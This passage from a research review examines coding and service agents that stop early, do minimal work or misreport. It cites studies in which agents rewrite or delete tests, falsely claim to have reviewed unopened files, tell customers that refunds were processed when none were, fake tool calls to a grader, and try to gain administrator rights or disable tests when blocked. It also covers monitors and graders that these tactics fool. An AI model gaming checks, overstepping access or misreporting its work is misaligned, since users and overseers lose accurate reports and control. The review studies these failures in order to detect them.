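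The records of Claude Opus 5.5's runs give more direct evidence. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% involved one the agent knew about but had not implemented correctly. In 153 of the 450 cases where colleagues asked it to wait for an answer, it never followed up. In 49 runs it stopped with assigned work still open, which is a premature stop under the strict definition. Almost a third of the requirements it reported as done failed their tests. Cornelißen notes that another AI model classified the agent's behaviour, so some of these counts may be wrong.

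The newest models can meet an all-or-nothing standard on some office work. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 nine-hour workdays, each combining routine duties with a project that involves several departments. To pass a day, the agent must complete every required duty without taking any prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models passed less than 20%. The agents had a company handbook, which may have made it easier to tell what remained to be done than in SWE-CoWork, where the requirements were scattered.

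### Minimal work and test tampering

An agent can also cheat to get a bad program past a test. Fu lists several ways: rewriting the test so that it always passes, putting the expected answers directly into the program, ending the program early to avoid the test, or altering the software that calculates the reward. The agents Fu describes did none of these things, but they did only enough work to pass the tests they expected.

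If an agent has rewritten a test, running the original version will expose the change. Minimal work passes the original version too, so finding its faults takes more tests or a person who compares the result with the request. Fu considers tampering relatively easy to catch by monitoring an agent's actions, whereas minimal work doesn't trigger an alert.

Researchers disagree about whether to call minimal work "reward hacking." Farquhar and colleagues use the term for any high reward that an agent earns in a way the designer would not want, so they include easy tests. Fu reserves it for exploiting a loophole. The empty-list program is a borderline case, because a function that always returns an empty list has the expected answer written into it. In the MONA experiment, the easy tests also weakened the grader, since the model's reward depended on them. In the runs Fu describes, the agents used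 their own tests to decide when to stop.

Cornelißen reports that agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 SWE-CoWork assignments that explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests. These edits could not have raised the official score, which came from private tests. Some may have been attempts to update old tests for the program's new behaviour.

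## Final reports that claim unfinished work is complete

An early stop does less harm when the agent reports what it left undone. In one test, Claude Opus 5 had to check 240 mathematical proofs. It reported that it had read 74 of them line by line and that the main gap in its review was a group of 113 unread proofs. On the same task, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. A user who trusted Sonnet 5's report would be relying on checks that never took place.

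In most AutoLab runs that the agent chooses to end, it claims the work is complete, but it is hard to prove that an open-ended task is unfinished. Comparing the agent's report with a record it did not write, such as a log of the files it opened or the final contents of a database, gives clearer evidence.

### Reviews of unopened files

The two proof reviews come from OverclaimBench, a set of five reviewing tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on it, 20 times per task. Three tasks involve code. The agent assesses the security of a billing service, reviews the configuration of a company's computing infrastructure, or decides whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two involve documents. In one, the agent reviews the proofs, and in the other, it plans a software team's next stretch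 of work from a backlog of 519 files. Each set of files contains one to four planted defects. In the infrastructure task, the defect is a fraud alarm with its automatic response switched off.

Nothing prevented the agents from doing the whole job. The tools worked, no run hit a time limit, and the largest set of files took up only 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models. The instructions also asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews.

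The coverage test is lenient. A file counts as opened if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appears in no other file, even if that line came from a search. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each report with the list of unopened files.

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). This alone doesn't show bad work, since a competent reviewer might reasonably skip some files. But in 409 of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed in its final report to have reviewed everything. In another 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in the remaining 152 it admitted it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

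| Model | Runs with unopened files | Of these: falsely claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
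| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |

Gemini's row covers only the two document tasks, because Gemini refused the other three. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim, but it usually did not mention the work it had skipped. A report can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. On the payments service, for example, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had opened only 136 of them. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews than the weaker ones.

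Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% that agents missed when they had opened every file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and almost none when they had not, so the false claim itself did not cause the misses. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of those runs were on the proof task, where the defects are hard to spot, but they had warned their users that the review was incomplete.

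These rates describe long, tedious reviews rather than agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues used large file sets and scattered the evidence because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The judging model seems to have classified reports consistently, though not necessarily accurately. It gave the same verdict all eight times for 91% of the incomplete runs, and most of its disagreements were over whether a misleading report had made an explicit claim or only left something out.

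### When other agents do the reading

Some harnesses let an agent start subagents, which are additional copies of a model that each do part of the work and report their findings. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six models to use subagents in 600 runs and forbade subagents in another 600.

With subagents, the average share of files opened rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but 93.8% of those incomplete reviews misled the user, compared with 80.7% without subagents.

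Although the percentage was higher with delegation, the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete. The number of reports that admitted gaps fell much more steeply, from 66 to 12, so when a delegated review was incomplete, the agent hardly ever disclosed it.

A main agent may not know which files its subagents skipped. In documentation quoted by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. That could explain why some agents didn't disclose skipped files, but not the misleading reports from agents that did all the reading themselves.

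### False success in customer service and personal apps

An agent can also misreport the result of its work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but a check of the system shows that it has not. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund is on its way when the database contains no refund.

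Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, and sorted the 1,730 failures by the wording of the agent's last message. A failure counted as a false success if the message used phrases such as "has been processed", and as an honest failure if it used phrases such as "I'm unable to" or offered to transfer the customer to a human. Human readers agreed with this sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

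False successes made up 45–48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. Most runs succeeded, so the risk for any one customer is lower than these percentages. About one in ten airline or retail conversations ended in a false success, compared with about one in 270 in telecom.

The settings differ in who can check the result. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, and the simulated customer has to rely on the agent's account of what it did. In the telecom tasks, which include fixing faulty devices, the customer can check whether the problem is gone. If the agent wrongly announces success, the customer may immediately tell it that nothing has changed, and the agent may then keep working or admit that it failed.

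This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. There is only one telecom domain, with 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in more ways than who can check the result. For example, troubleshooting may end more often with a transfer to a human, which counts as honest. Advani treats the effect of independent checking as a hypothesis for further study. Models also differed widely, with false success accounting for 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's.

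The second set of data doesn't require interpreting an agent's wording. In AppWorld, agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, music, shopping and payments, then record either "success" or "fail" in a database. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry. This figure leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded nothing, and two agent designs that always recorded success. It also comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so it is a poor guide to current rates.

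AppWorld also shows that agents can falsely claim success after long runs. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made fewer requests to the apps than agents that admitted failure, with an average of 23 compared with 37. On the hardest tasks they had made more, with an average of 51 compared with 34. Making agents work longer might therefore prevent some false claims on easy tasks, but it would help less on hard ones, where agents had already explored at length.

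### Reports from developers' own sessions

Benchmark designers choose the tasks they give agents, sometimes because those tasks bring out the fault. But *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. It compared each final report with the harness's log of the agent's actions. On average, the report mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only the report could recover about a fifth of the log. Reports were no less complete in sessions where a human later had to correct the work.

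Much of this thinness comes from how short the reports are and how the method counts omissions. Reports averaged about four claims and sessions about 65 actions, and the method matches each claim to at most one action. If an agent ran the tests twenty times and reported that they pass, nineteen of those runs would count as omitted, though few developers would want them listed.

A thin report can still be accurate, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how many claims were false. They used a language model to judge the claims that simple matching rules could not settle, then checked its verdicts by coding 99 of those claims by hand. The model's verdicts matched theirs on only 55 claims, when chance alone would give about 45. The model marked 66 claims as supported, while they marked 36. Because agreement was so low, they draw no conclusion about how often the reports were false.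 The hand-coded sample can't be used to estimate a rate either, because it includes only claims the rules could not settle and was deliberately chosen to mix the model's different verdicts.

They also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. This would be consistent with an agent writing its report from what it intended to do. But some of the effect may come from how their index is calculated. The index compares how well the report fits the plan with how well it fits the log. The report can fit the plan better than it fits the log only when the two diverge, because if an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan.

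*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. This is compatible with OverclaimBench's 80.4% because the 2% counts only severe cases and includes every session, whereas the OverclaimBench figure covers only runs that had left files unopened, on tasks designed to be tedious. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Smyth et al., 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes in which an agent departed from what its developer wanted.

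Many false reports start from something the agent really did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes the gap between that real action and the broader outcome the report claims. For example, in AgentSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in both example cases. It had run earlier versions, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

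### Error, habit or deception

An agent that writes a false report may be mistaken about what it did. It may also be writing the usual summary of a finished task out of habit, without checking it against the record. Or it may be deceiving the user, meaning it has the true information and makes the false claim in order to be believed. OverclaimBench defines a false claim without reference to intent, so its main figures are compatible with all three explanations.

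Some false reports look like honest mistakes. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to approve a single flawed proof. When it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the change, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking the proof it was given.

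Other false claims of completion are harder to explain as mistakes. An agent might overlook five unopened files out of 240, but it is less likely to overlook 239. Sincere mistakes should become rarer as the amount of unread material grows. But in OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

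If false reports were sincere mistakes, some should understate what the agent achieved. In AgentSWE, Wang and colleagues found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure. The numbers are small, however, and not every error in the false reports clearly favored the agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two test tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although one had scored 36 and 22. The same report did make the agent's work look better by leaving out four tasks on which its final version had done worse.

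The best evidence that an agent can know its work is unfinished when it claims otherwise comes from its written reasoning. In a session that Zhang describes, an agent had to convert a set of tests and could not get one of them to work. Just before the final report, it wrote in its reasoning, "There's one test that I removed". It then reported the conversion as complete and did not mention the removal. The agent knew about the removal but may have left it out from habit, since its reasoning contains no plan to hide it and goes straight on to a "brief summary". Advani describes similar reasoning in failed customer-service runs, where Qwen3-Max-Thinking argued that the action should have succeeded instead of checking whether it had.

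Agents have deliberately deceived graders in other settings. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their records, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The incident shows what agents can do under pressure to pass a test, but not that an agent summarising a routine code review is also trying to deceive.

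Training could produce either the habit or the deception. If a grader sees only the final report, admitting that work is unfinished may score lower than confidently claiming it is complete. Even a grader that checks the result can fail to discourage false claims. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) notes that common benchmarks give an invented result and an honest report of failure the same score when both answers are wrong. If that score is zero and the grader sometimes accepts a false claim, false claims score higher on average than honest reports.

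Language models used as graders are easy to fool in this way. Advani asked five of them to tell false successes from real ones. The best had a 64% chance of ranking a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing language made the models more likely to consider a task complete, whatever the outcome. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar result from a user's point of view, that AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at the work itself, especially where it is hard to check.

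Rewarding honesty has not yet stopped models from claiming that unfinished work is complete. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. Those reviews were tedious but possible, so the training on impossible tasks may not have carried over to them.

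Habit, probably reinforced by training, best explains most of this evidence. It accounts for why the claims depend so little on how much the agent read, and why they tend to overstate how much was finished. Some cases are probably honest mistakes, particularly where subagents did the reading. Some ordinary completion claims could be deliberate deception, but there is little evidence for this.

One experiment that could separate the explanations more directly would ask the agent, after its report, which files it had opened. An agent that lists them correctly had the correct information available, which would rule out simple error. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this by fixing a failed tool result in advance and showing it to the model before it reports. False claims were much rarer under a reporting policy called an evidence contract, while useful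 responses remained common. This suggests that many false claims do not come from an inability to recognise the failure. But a careless agent and a deceptive one might both improve under such a policy, so the result does not distinguish between them.

To tell deception from habit, researchers could vary whether the user can check the report. They would tell half the agents that the user will see a full log of their actions, and the other half that the user will see only the report. A deceptive agent has a reason to make fewer false claims when the user can see the log, while an agent acting out of habit should make about as many either way. But mentioning the log might also remind a careless agent to consult it, so the experiment would need a third group that is told to check its own log but not told what the user will see.

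## What more work would have gained and when stopping is right

Stopping early wastes the remaining time only if the agent could have used it to improve its work. Nobody can observe what a stopped run would have achieved, so researchers estimate it from similar runs that continued.

### Runs that kept going

Zheng and colleagues had several runs of each model on each AutoLab and FrontierSWE task. When a run ended early, they looked for other runs by the same model on the same task that were still going at that moment and had a score within five points of it. By the deadline, these matched runs had gained an average of a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

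The main weakness of the comparison is that nobody made a stopped agent continue. An agent may stop because it has run out of ideas, while the matched run continues because it has just found a promising one. In that case the stopped agent would have gained less than its match had it continued. Zheng and colleagues tested part of this objection on AutoLab by matching runs more strictly. Matched runs that had gone about as long without improving as the stopped run gained 4.7 points, and those with similar recent gains gained 6.4. Runs that met both conditions gained 8.4, although the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 14. Differences in recent progress therefore don't account for the gains, but the records don't show what each agent still had left to try.

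The agents' closing messages are some evidence of whether they were right to stop. In about a quarter of the AutoLab self-stops, the agent claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. Another run of the same model overtook 24% of these runs, compared with 46% of the runs that ended with some other completion claim and 66% of the accidental stops. The claim to have reached a limit was still wrong at least 24% of the time, and perhaps more often, since runs that no other run overtook may also have had room to improve.

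A typical early stop leaves 80 minutes unused on a two-hour AutoLab task. If the matched runs needed all of that time, they gained roughly three and a half points an hour.

Extra time can help far more on tasks that an agent has to learn by trial. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks for another model, and their score depends partly on whether the tasks have the right difficulty. An agent can find the difficulty only by running the other model on a draft and seeing how often it passes, and then it has to adjust the draft. One agent, Kimi K3, raised its score from 0.184 to 0.541 when the time limit increased from 45 minutes to three hours, mainly because it could calibrate the difficulty better. Extra time eventually stops helping, as it did after about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on *PostTrainBench*.

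### Dry spells and headroom

A common rule in machine learning is to end a training job after a set period without improvement. A harness could apply the same rule to an agent, for example by ending any run after half an hour without a new best score. Zheng and colleagues found that such a period without improvement helps predict when the next improvement will come, but not how large it will be.

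They again compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same moment. On FrontierSWE, each doubling of the time since the last improvement cut the odds of a new best score in the next step by 26%. On AutoLab it cut them by 8%, though that estimate is also compatible with no effect. The time since the last improvement had no detectable effect on the size of the next one on either benchmark.

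The size of an improvement depended on headroom, meaning how far the run was below the reference level for its task. When a run that was 10 points behind the others next improved, its gain was 6.5 points larger than theirs on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. These differences are large, since the average improvement was 14.2 points on AutoLab and 9.9 on FrontierSWE. New best scores were usually close to the level other runs had reached, so a run far below that level had more to gain from a breakthrough.

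When 35% of the time had passed, two GLM-5.2 runs on the same AutoLab task had each gone about a tenth of the budget without improving. The run that had 65 points at that point gained another 22.7 before it ended, while the run that had 91 gained 1.0. A stopping rule based only on the time since the last improvement would have ended both.

The ceiling accounts for part of this pattern, since a score of 91 out of 100 can't rise by 22 points. But the pattern also holds well below the ceiling. Among runs that had scored at least 5 points but were still below the top quarter of other models' results, each additional 10 points of score went with about 1.4 fewer points gained over the next tenth of the budget, or around half the average gain for such runs.

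Stalled runs had usually fallen behind. Without an adjustment for score, they gained more than the other runs, so a harness that ends stalled runs will often end those with the most left to gain.

### When another step is worth its cost

Zheng and colleagues built these findings into the stopping rule described earlier, under which another step is worth taking if its chance of an improvement (π), times the expected size of that improvement (μ), exceeds its cost in points (c):

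π × μ > c.

The model ties μ to headroom and also assumes that π never rises as the run or the dry spell gets longer. An improvement ends the dry spell, so it can raise π again.

Suppose that a step costs 0.5 points and has a 10% chance of bringing an improvement if the agent has just made one. After a long dry spell, the chance falls to 5%. The expected gain from one more step is then:

| Expected size of the improvement | Expected gain at a 10% chance | Expected gain at a 5% chance |
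|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 7 points | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 12 points | 1.2 | 0.6 |

An agent that expects an improvement of 12 points should continue, even after the stretch without improvement, because 0.6 is still more than the 0.5 it gives up by continuing. If it expects only 2 points, it should stop, even if it set a new best score a minute ago.

The dry spell can change the decision only for runs between these cases. A step breaks even if a success is expected to add 5 points when the chance of success is 10%, or 10 points when the chance is 5%. If a success is expected to add 7 points, the next step after a dry spell isn't worth taking by itself, but a success would restore the higher chance and could make later steps worthwhile. The proof doesn't establish whether the agent should continue in that case.

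To prove that the 2-point run should stop, we have to consider later steps as well as the next one, because a step that isn't worthwhile on its own might lead to others that are. Under the assumptions, the best score never falls, so headroom never grows and the expected size of an improvement never exceeds 2 points. The chance of an improvement also stays at or below 10% from now on. Every later step therefore adds at most 0.2 points on average, less than the 0.5 needed to justify it. The proof that the 12-point run should continue is simpler, because taking one more step and then stopping is already better than stopping now.

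Zheng and colleagues estimated from the recorded runs that the time since an agent's last improvement would change the decision to stop or continue at about 20% of steps on AutoLab and 28% on FrontierSWE. At the other steps, the decision depends only on how much room is left for improvement and how much time has passed.

They then tested the idea with a program that ends a run when its headroom and elapsed time suggest that more work will gain little, and starts a new run if the agent quits. The program measured headroom against the 75th percentile of other models' scores on the task. When it used half the time budget on average, it scored 5.9 points higher than the best simpler rules on AutoLab and 5.4 points higher on FrontierSWE. A version that used the dry spell instead of headroom gained only 2.6 and 1.2 points. These results come from replaying recorded runs, not from live agents. The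 program also needs other models' scores on the same task, which a team working on a new problem won't have.

Some models gained mainly from stopping sooner. On AutoLab, the program raised the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which often works until the time limit, by 14.2 points. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro already tend to stop early, and their scores changed by between −0.1 and 1.7 points.

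The same early stop can be right or wrong depending on the penalty for each step. At 0.5 points per step, the penalty for using a full 40-step budget is 20 points. Using the 80 minutes left after a typical early stop would then add a penalty of more than 13 points for an average gain of 4.8, so stopping is better. A user who has already reserved the processor saves nothing by stopping and gives up that average gain.

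### Benchmark scores and working time

When an agent stops, its score stays fixed for the rest of the benchmark's time budget. The average rate of improvement across all runs is therefore the share of runs still working multiplied by the average rate among those runs. On AutoLab, the overall average fell from 79.7 points per full budget early on to 9.1 towards the end. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 28% of the fall came from runs that had ended and the rest from slower progress in the runs that continued. Part of the flattening in a score curve can therefore come from agents stopping, even if it looks like a limit on what the models can do.

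The effect is strong enough to reorder the models. Zheng and colleagues took the points each model gained after the first 5% of the budget and divided them first by the declared budget, then by the time the agents had spent working:

| Model | Gain per declared budget | Rank | Gain per budget of working time | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.9 | 1 | 64.7 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.2 | 2 | 59.9 | 6 |
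| Kimi K2.7 | 49.1 | 3 | 71.5 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.4 | 4 | 78.6 | 3 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 43.5 | 5 | 59.6 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.6 | 6 | 122.8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.3 | 7 | 118.6 | 2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, the two earliest to stop, rank last by declared budget and first by working time. The working-time ranking somewhat overstates their performance, because they work mostly early in the budget, when every model improves easily. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared all seven models between 5% and 20% of the budget, when at least 77% of each model's runs were still going. Gemini remained first and GPT-5.5 came third, so easy early gains explain little of the reversal.

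GPT-5.5's low AutoLab score is good evidence of what a user will get by leaving it alone with such a task in that harness. It is much weaker evidence that the model can't do research engineering, and a developer might raise the score considerably just by changing the harness. But the model's scoring rate per working hour doesn't show how far it would get if it kept working, either. At a constant rate, GPT-5.5 would reach 118.6 points over the full time budget, which is above the maximum of 100, so it would have to slow down. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the runs with a fresh attempt after each quit, Claude Opus 4.7 went from leading GPT-5.5 by 9.2 points to trailing it by 3.4, a gap too uncertain to show which model is better.

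Time limits can also understate the ability of slow agents. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) examined this on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through typed commands. Agents built on one company's models scored differently with different harnesses, but most of the gap closed when they had more time, because the better harness had mostly made them faster. Extra time helped less with small open models such as Qwen 3.5 9B, which stopped improving with more tasks still unsolved.

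### Working past a correct answer

On a task with a definite goal, an agent gains nothing by continuing once the work is correct. *Termination Lag* measured how long coding agents keep working after that point by saving the agent's patch after every step and later running the official tests, which the agents never saw, on each version. In successful runs by two open models, Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, the median share of steps taken after the first correct patch was 35% to 60%, depending on the model and task set. For Claude Haiku 5.5 it was 54%, and a typical run had a correct patch by step 9 and continued for another 10 steps.

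The agents spent about half to two thirds of these extra steps running tests and other checks, and much of the rest reading files. In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one.

Not all of this work is wasted, because a patch can't be confirmed as correct without checking it. Qwen3-Coder's first edit was already correct in 82% of the runs in which it eventually found a correct fix to a Python project. Stopping every run at the first edit would have lost the other 18%, whereas continuing ruined only 1%. For Seed-OSS, another open model, on a harder set of tasks, stopping at the first edit would have lost 62% and continuing ruined 4%. Some of the checking could surely be cut, but skipping it all would lose far more correct fixes than it saved.

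### Working on a hopeless task

Agents also keep working when they have little or no chance of success. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models recognise when this is the case. The tasks were solving box-pushing puzzles, answering questions by searching, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded each run without enforcing a budget, then showed the model its own history up to each turn and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or answer that finishing within the budget was impossible.

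In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after they had used 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, their estimates of how much more of the budget they needed were too low more often than too high.

"Impossible" here means impossible within a set budget, which was as small as 2,500 tokens for the puzzles, so some of these runs might have succeeded with a larger one. Ending each run at the first "impossible" would still have saved from 28% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering overall success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In an ordinary run, nobody asks the agent whether it can finish within its budget, and it may go on without considering that.

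In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults into the working environments of 102 software repairs that agents could normally attempt. Some faults, such as a read-only disk, made the repair impossible without outside help, while others cleared after a retry. For each fault that needed help, the researchers defined the evidence an agent would have to see before it had good reason to stop, and recorded the step at which the agent had seen that evidence.

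In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a code library in a folder that only an administrator could change. By the fifth step, the agent had failed to edit the library, seen who owned the folder and failed to change the permissions. It kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator rights and disabled the test it was supposed to pass. It stopped only when it reached the 80-step limit.

Across eight models, agents had enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and about a third of the runs reached the limit. In 3.9% of runs, the agent also tried something unsafe, such as guessing a password or removing a test, always after it had enough evidence to stop.

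### Ending doomed runs early

If agents are slow to recognise a hopeless run, a separate program could end it for them and, in principle, save time. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed coding runs and located the step at which each had effectively lost the task. The median such step came 28% of the way through the run. In 29 of the runs the agent eventually submitted a faulty patch, and in the other 18 it worked until the step limit.

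Detecting that point during a run is harder. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predicted failure from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. In the best case, stopping the runs predicted to fail saved 60.2% of the generated tokens and kept about 90% of the successes. The agents were small models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were games and shopping exercises of up to 20 rounds, so the result may not hold for work that lasts for hours.

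Other monitors use only the agent's visible actions, so they can supervise commercial models. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model to monitor software repairs this way. It reduced token use by 14.6–20.4%, with a threshold meant to stop no more than about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

Stopping runs early is worthwhile only if it saves more than the cost of the monitor and of the lost runs that would have succeeded. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) accounted for all three in *StopLoss*. On a harder set of repairs by GPT-5.6 Luna, their small monitor cut the cost per solved task by 24.2%, but it ended 28% of the runs that would have succeeded. On an easier set, it kept 99% of the successes but caught only 5% of the failures, and it cut the cost per solved task by 4.5%. Even an accurate monitor can cost more than it saves. On repairs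 by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5 predicted failure better than any other monitor in the study, but its fees raised the cost per solved task by about a third.

Much of the apparent skill of such monitors may come from recognising hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of an agent that completed one repair in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A monitor that always predicts failure on the harder repair will look accurate over the 20 runs, even though it can't predict which attempts at either repair will fail.

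Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. Early in a run, existing monitors ranked the failing run as riskier only 50–55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With a fixed number of tokens to spend, ending runs early became worthwhile only when monitors ranked the pair correctly about 84–93% of the time. Below that, information about difficulty was more useful for deciding which tasks to spend tokens on. This is consistent with the savings in *StopLoss*, because abandoning hard tasks can lower the cost of each solved task while reducing the number solved.

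The benefit of stopping a run also depends on what replaces it. Jain and Vedam (2026) calculated in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* that a monitor that is right 90% of the time can lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35. These figures hold, for example, if half of all runs would succeed and the monitor is wrong equally often about runs that would succeed and runs that would fail. In every 100 runs, it then stops 45 that would fail and 5 that would succeed. If all 50 replacements fail, the user loses 5 successes, but if 40 of them succeed, the user has a net gain of 35.

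### How one model can stop both too early and too late

Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two models that stopped earliest on AutoLab, often worked too long on the repairs that needed outside help. It reached the step limit in 40.5% of those runs and made an average of 56 tool calls after it had enough evidence to stop.

The difference may depend on whether the agent has something to submit. On AutoLab, an agent quickly has an improved version to submit, and agents often stop soon after submitting. In a blocked repair, the agent can't produce a fix, so it has no submission to stop after. An agent that tends to stop after submitting would therefore stop early on open-ended tasks and late on hopeless ones, without weighing the value of more work in either case. In the stopping model, this means ignoring how large the next improvement could be on AutoLab. On the blocked repair, it means ignoring that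 the chance of any improvement is zero, so there is no reason to continue even if the headroom is large.

The lengths of ordinary coding runs are consistent with this account. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. But hard tasks would also make failed runs longer, so length alone doesn't establish the cause.

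The GPT models fit less well. GPT-5.5 also stops early on AutoLab, but neither version of GPT-5.6 that Chen and colleagues tested ever reached the step limit on a blocked repair. Both typically stopped about 11 calls after they had enough evidence. A general readiness to end runs would explain that behaviour without reference to submissions.

Chen and colleagues also gave the agents a tool for reporting a blocked task to a human, with instructions for using it. The agents could already end a run by marking their work as unverified, but the new tool let them submit a report instead of a fix. The share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7% across all eight models, and by 40 percentage points, to almost zero, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The instructions, rather than the tool itself, may account for some of this drop.

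The tool also caused some premature stops. In ten runs, the fault would have cleared after two failed calls, but agents reported it to a human and submitted no repair. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, which had never worked too long as measured by the step limit. The model's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

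## How well agents judge their own work and their remaining time

An agent might stop early because it is mistaken about its situation. It may believe that its work is better than it is, that nothing required is missing, or that it is about to run out of time or room in its context window. If this explanation is right, an agent that knew the truth would carry on. In the stopping model, the mistaken agent underestimates the chance or size of the next improvement, or overestimates the resources needed to look for one.

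Agents' misjudgments of their work or remaining time explain early stopping only if they affect when agents stop, so evidence of overconfidence alone is not enough. If they have this effect, models that overrate their work more would stop earlier. Agents that stop with work unfinished would report that it is complete, since an agent that can list what is missing isn't mistaken about it. Agents that misjudge their time would mention that it is running out, or give wrong answers when asked how long they have worked. Correcting the mistaken belief would also make an agent keep going.

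### Confidence before, during and after a task

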